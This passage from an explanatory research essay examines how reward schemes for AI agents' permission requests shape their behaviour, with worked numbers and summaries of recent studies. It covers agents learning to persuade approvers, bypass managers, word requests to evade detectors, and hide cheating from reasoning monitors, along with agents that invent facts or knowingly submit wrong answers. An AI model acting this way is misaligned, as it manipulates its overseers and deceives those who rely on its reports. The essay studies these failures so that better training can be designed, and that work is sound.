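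For the address correction, granting the request fixes the record and refusing it leaves the customer with the wrong address, so the request scores well. For the database, granting the request produces a better report but also opens thousands of payment records. Persuasive wording can't change either simulated ending or how much weight the rater gives to each. This method essentially produces warrant labels from simulations, and it requires two simulated endings for every kind of request. It doesn't reward clear explanations, and it works only if the simulation shows the harm. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may miss cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes.

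### Approval that a model has to learn

The approval scores in the Camera Dropbox gridworld were exact, which no rater of permission requests can match. Heath tried more realistic substitutes with five kinds of approval:

- exact scores, as in the original experiment
- exact scores with random noise
- exact scores altered to be systematically wrong
- scores from classifiers trained on past attempts
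- scores from the same kind of classifiers after calibration, which adjusts their estimated probabilities to match how often things really happen

The learned approval score comes from two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to an attempt that ends as intended, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The score is the first probability minus the second.

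Heath trained agents for 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps, whereas the original runs took about a million. The best result with a calibrated classifier came from a run of 1,536 steps, with 512 examples to train the classifiers:

| Measure | Exact approval, original data | Best calibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 0.0% | 0.0% |
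| Pushes in one box, as intended | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned score is safe. The agent mostly failed to do anything useful, and blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the roughly −0.5 that an agent would get by wandering for all 50 moves. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Most configurations also had only one run, so the 11.9% could change considerably on a second run.

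An earlier result from Farquhar and colleagues supports this caution. When they removed approval, agents needed to look further ahead to learn the task but hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. A low rate of hacking can therefore come from a lack of useful guidance.

The agent with exact approval had about 650 times as much training as the agent with learned approval, so the second agent's low success rate doesn't show that learned approval is bad at teaching the task. Training both for the same number of steps would separate the effect of the rater from the effect of training length. With a million steps, learned approval might produce an agent that behaves as intended, or one that has found positions where the classifiers fail to recognize a hack.

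A similar rater for permissions would learn from finished attempts that a developer had labelled. One classifier would estimate the chance that a request leads to a good report within the agent's authority, and the other would estimate the chance that it leads to overreach. This might take less work than labelling every task, since a few hundred or a few thousand examples could cover many more requests. However, the examples would bring outcome information into the approval score. If the labels missed overreach that followed a persuasive request, the classifiers would learn that persuasive wording predicts success, and MONA would reward that wording before the manager replied.

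Heath did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, whether the rater or the agent finishes the task. The loan experiment is so far the main evidence on both variants. Farquhar and colleagues leave it to others to find out which method gives the best balance in a realistic setting.

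## Charging the agent for permission requests

A developer can deduct reward for permission requests without changing the approver, the rater or the training method. This takes a line or two of code. The effect on persuasion depends on whether the deduction applies to every request, only to refused requests, or only to requests that a detector classes as persuasive.

### Three charges on the sales report

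The table applies each charge to the request for the customer database. The flat fee is 0.31 and the fee for a refusal is 0.3. The third charge is 0.5 and uses a detector that catches 80% of persuasive requests and never flags a plain one.

| Charge | Does not ask | Asks plainly | Persuades | Gain from persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Every request | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
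| Refused requests | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Detected persuasion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

A flat fee reduces the reward for both kinds of request equally, so persuading always earns 0.25 more than asking plainly. Asking plainly earns less than not asking once the fee exceeds 0.05, but persuading still earns more than not asking until the fee reaches 0.30. With a fee of 0.10, for example, persuading earns 0.60, not asking 0.40 and asking plainly 0.35, so the agent gains only from manipulative requests.

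A flat fee may also fail to discourage an agent that always asks. If every attempt in a GRPO group includes one request, the fee lowers all the scores equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

Charging only for refusals increases the gain from persuasion, although it looks fairer because a refusal is some evidence that the request was bad. A persuasive agent is refused less often and so is charged less often. A fee of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the value of a grant, and the gain from persuasion becomes (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.40. Persuading earns less than not asking only if the fee exceeds 0.75, and the gain over a plain request is then above 0.62. A denial limit that ends the attempt has a similar side effect, since it makes a grant more valuable on the last request before the limit.

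Of the three charges, only the one on detected persuasion makes persuading worse for the agent than asking plainly. How well it discourages persuasion depends on the detector. It also leaves the plain request for the database at 0.45, so the agent would still ask for access it shouldn't have.

### Warranted requests pay the fee too

With a flat fee of 0.31, asking for permission to correct the customer's address is still worth 0.72 − 0.31 = 0.41, but less important requests are no longer worth making. Suppose an agent answering a complaint wants to read the customer's order history, which any careful manager would allow. The history raises the chance of a good answer from 0.5 to 0.8, and the simulated manager grants the request 80% of the time, so asking is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 before the fee. After the fee, asking loses 0.07, so training teaches the agent not to ask.

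Adjusting the fee can't fix this. The persuasive request for the database was worth 0.30, so any flat fee that stops it also stops every warranted request worth less than 0.30. A flat fee blocks requests based on how much they help the agent, regardless of whether a careful person would grant them.

A fee can also push the agent to bypass the manager, just as over-refusal can. Even for the address correction, asking earns less after the fee than the expected 0.50 from an unauthorized route that works half the time.

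A fee also changes what the agent asks for. If each message reduces the agent's reward by 0.31, the agent loses less by asking for everything in one message than by sending three that each ask for one thing. Charging for each permission instead would favour a single broad permission over three narrow ones.

### Experiments that put a price on questions

The closest experiments charge for questions or expert help, not for permission requests. They show fairly clearly that the charge has to be part of training. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) told seven open models how many points they would lose by consulting an expert instead of answering alone. A correct answer earned 1 point. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer scored below the model's own wrong answer. The models still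 consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. In four of them, raising the waiting charge from 0 to 0.1 points increased consultation by 12 to 14 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on the scoring rules cut the expected points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. But when You et al. trained one model with a single fixed waiting cost and then moved the deduction to answering without asking, the model made worse choices than before training. It may have learned to avoid asking rather than to weigh the cost.

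Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning and priced each question by the effort it demanded. Their agent worked on vaguely worded coding and research tasks and could question a simulated user who knew the full instructions. A question that those instructions answered was free. One that the user couldn't answer cost 0.1, and one that would have sent the user off to read code or documents cost 0.5. If all of its questions were free ones, the agent earned a bonus of 0.05. Preliminary runs separated the effects of the charges and the bonus:

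| Reward for questions | Questions asked | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charges or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Charges only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Charges and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The charges removed about 96% of needless questions and 70% of good ones, even though good questions incurred no charge. The small bonus restored some of the good questions without adding needless ones. These figures count questions, not solved tasks, so some of the lost good questions may have been redundant.

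With the full scheme, the agent asked questions on 100% of vague coding tasks, up from 50%, and still seldom asked when instructions were precise. A penalty that depends on the question can evidently teach an agent when to ask. The scheme suited real people less well. In a study with 33 programmers, participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of the trained agent's sessions, but the agent asked them more high-effort questions than the untrained model did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator's effort estimates, which don't fully match real users'.

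The method keeps the total reward between 0 and 1, so a fee can't reduce the reward for a failed attempt, which is already 0. If permission requests followed the same rule, a persuasive request for the database with a fee of 0.31 would earn an average of 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.48, still more than not asking. The fee would have to exceed 0.43 to make asking the worse option.

Raising a price can also remove help that was worth having. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), a small controller decides when a cheap model should consult a stronger one on software tasks, and each consultation reduces its reward. These are the results at three prices, where a price of 1 would make consulting at every opportunity cost about as much as one solved task is worth:

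| Price | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% |
| 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% |

The cheap model working alone solved 18.0%. Sowietzki and colleagues derived the two higher-priced policies from runs recorded at the lowest price, without retraining, so fresh training might lose less. Still, the controller acted in line with its reward when it gave up consultations that solved tasks because they had become too expensive.

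### Guessing, giving up and going ahead

An agent that stops asking still lacks the permission or fact it needed, and current agents tend to proceed without it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, succeeded 86.0% of the time with full information and 5.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked an average of one question per task, although each task had about four gaps.

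Some agents made up what they needed. GPT-5.4 based its answer on a column that, according to its instructions, did not exist in the production database. Others saw the problem but didn't tell the colleague. In eight of the 20 failures where Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or invented something, it had evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that need the user's approval, such as going ahead with a purchase after the price has risen. Agents asked every expected question on the tasks they completed, but only 37% to 40% of the expected questions on the tasks they failed. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of tasks when it had the user's answers from the start and 12.8% when the user refused to give any, so guessing was a poor substitute for asking. A fixed penalty for each request would still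 reinforce the occasional lucky guess, because a correct guess earns the full reward without the penalty.

A fee can also lead agents to delay asking. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which an agent can search records for a missing fact or pay a fee to ask a person. In one of their examples, the fact is in the records with probability 0.6, and each search costs 0.1 and finds it half the time if it is there. The best policy is to ask at once when the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The sixth search has only about a 2% chance of success. Wang and colleagues argue against judging agents solely by how rarely they ask.

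Searching does no harm in that model, but an agent without permission might search by trying an old password or looking for a copy of the database. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) found a drawback to waiting in a much more benign setting. When an agent had to fail three times instead of once before getting help with crafting a stone pickaxe, the share of human involvement fell from nearly 30% to 10%. But on tasks with many stages, too much independence raised the risk that the agent would reach a state it couldn't recover from.

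The July 2026 post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests how training might produce this persistence. An agent that has run out of legitimate ideas can tell the user it is stuck or start looking for a way to cheat. If the training environment has no simulated user, or never rewards the agent for returning to one, the agent can earn reward only by continuing. Over many such environments, it learns to "never stop, no matter what". Adding a few tasks that reward giving up may not help much. If those tasks are all short, the agent may learn to admit defeat early or not at all.

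The author calls this conjecture speculative and acknowledges having no direct evidence about how careless simulated users are. If it is right, charging for requests would make things worse, because going back to the manager would then reduce the agent's reward.

### Charging for what a detector finds

In the table, the detector caught 80% of persuasive requests, and persuading earned 0.30. Training would then favour whatever the detector misses. Suppose the agent comes across wording that wins the database half the time and that the detector flags only one time in ten. That wording earns

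0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.60,

well above the 0.45 for a plain request. The REALab agent that learned to tamper without triggering its detector did much the same, as did the loan agents that hid nationality in the tone of a summary.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this pattern in a reasoning model in 2025. They trained it on coding tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalized any stated intention to cheat. The stated intentions largely disappeared but much of the cheating continued, so the monitor lost most of its value as a warning. Later studies have reported similar effects, including models that replaced the penalized words and kept reasoning as before. Baker and colleagues advised developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

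A better detector might not be enough. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment called *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Researchers collected a model's answers to programming problems under a prompt that permitted special-casing of faulty tests. They discarded every answer that special-cased a test, then trained a model on the rest with the prompt removed. The model cheated far more than it had before training. If the same is true of persuasion, removing every visibly manipulative request could leave some of the tendency to persuade in place.

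The detector's mistakes also penalize honest agents. Explaining what is wrong with the customer's address is worth 0.18. If the detector mistook 40% of such explanations for persuasion, the average charge would be 0.20, and the agent would do better to leave it out.

### Allowances, audits and bonuses

One fix is to allow the first few requests without a penalty. *Learning to Trust* (2025) combines a penalty for each request with a counter that removes the option to ask once it reaches zero. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also limits the number of questions a simulated household robot can ask. The version trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each question, kept its accuracy high while asking less often than a version that followed written examples.

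With one free request per task, the address correction keeps its full value of 0.72 and the order history its 0.24. But the persuasive request for the database is also free, so it still earns 0.70. An allowance discourages that request only when the agent has a better use for it. If one task included both the address correction and the sales report, and the agent could make only one request, it would choose the correction, since 0.72 is more than the 0.30 it could gain by persuading the approver to grant access to the database.

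A fee that depends on a later audit is better aimed. Suppose an auditor checks a share *a* of grants against the record of what happened and deducts *f* for each unwarranted one. Then

gain from persuasion = (0.5 − *a* × *f*) × 0.5.

If the auditor checks every grant, a fee of 0.5 brings the gain to zero. If it checks one in ten, the fee has to be 5. A training set-up can't charge that much if it never lets the total reward fall below zero. The most it can take from an audited attempt is the reward for the report, so access to the database would still be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.40 without it. Checking every grant is simpler, and it is feasible in a simulation because the record is complete.

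The agent incurs the fee for a warranted request only when the auditor wrongly faults it. If the auditor wrongly faulted 2% of warranted requests, a fee of 0.5 would lower the agent's reward by an average of 0.01 per warranted request. The audit in effect labels requests as warranted or unwarranted after the event, so it can take account of needs that nobody foresaw.

The auditor must judge whether the agent should have had the access, not whether the access helped. *Ask on Demand* (2026) trains a small model to approve or deny one agent's requests for help from other agents. It labels each past request by its results, approving those that raised the team's reward, or that lowered the remaining cost when the reward was unchanged. This rule is sensible when agents ask each other for help. With the customer database, it would approve a request that should be denied, because access makes a correct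 report more likely.

Developers can also reward good requests. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At those rates, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. On held-out tasks, it found more of the gaps, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

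Those rates would be too low for permissions, since a charge of 0.1 leaves the persuasive request for the database at 0.60. With a charge of 0.31 for unwarranted requests and a bonus of 0.3 for warranted ones, persuading earns 0.39, less than not asking, and requesting the order history earns 0.54. The bonus has to depend on a label or an audit. If the agent received the bonus whenever the manager agreed, each grant would be worth 0.8 and the gain from persuasion would be 0.40, the same as with the fee on refusals. The developer should also give the bonus only once per permission, and only if the agent then uses that permission for the task. Otherwise the agent could collect bonuses for access it doesn't need.

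A bonus can't bring back permission requests once the agent has stopped making them entirely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each clarifying question according to how much information it gains, but this gives no signal in attempts where the agent asks nothing. If a penalty has already stopped the agent from asking, the developer would have to go back to an earlier copy of the agent, or train it on examples of good requests before adding the bonus.

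The developer can also penalize an agent for failing without having asked. In the evaluation that Sun and colleagues use, an agent loses marks if it answers a vague request wrongly without having asked anything. Suppose the agent answering the complaint loses 0.3 whenever it fails without having asked for the order history. Not asking then earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Asking earns 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.31 = 0.43, even with the flat fee of 0.31, so the agent again has a reason to ask. The agent writing the sales report isn't penalized for not asking for the database, because the database is not on the list of permissions it should have requested.
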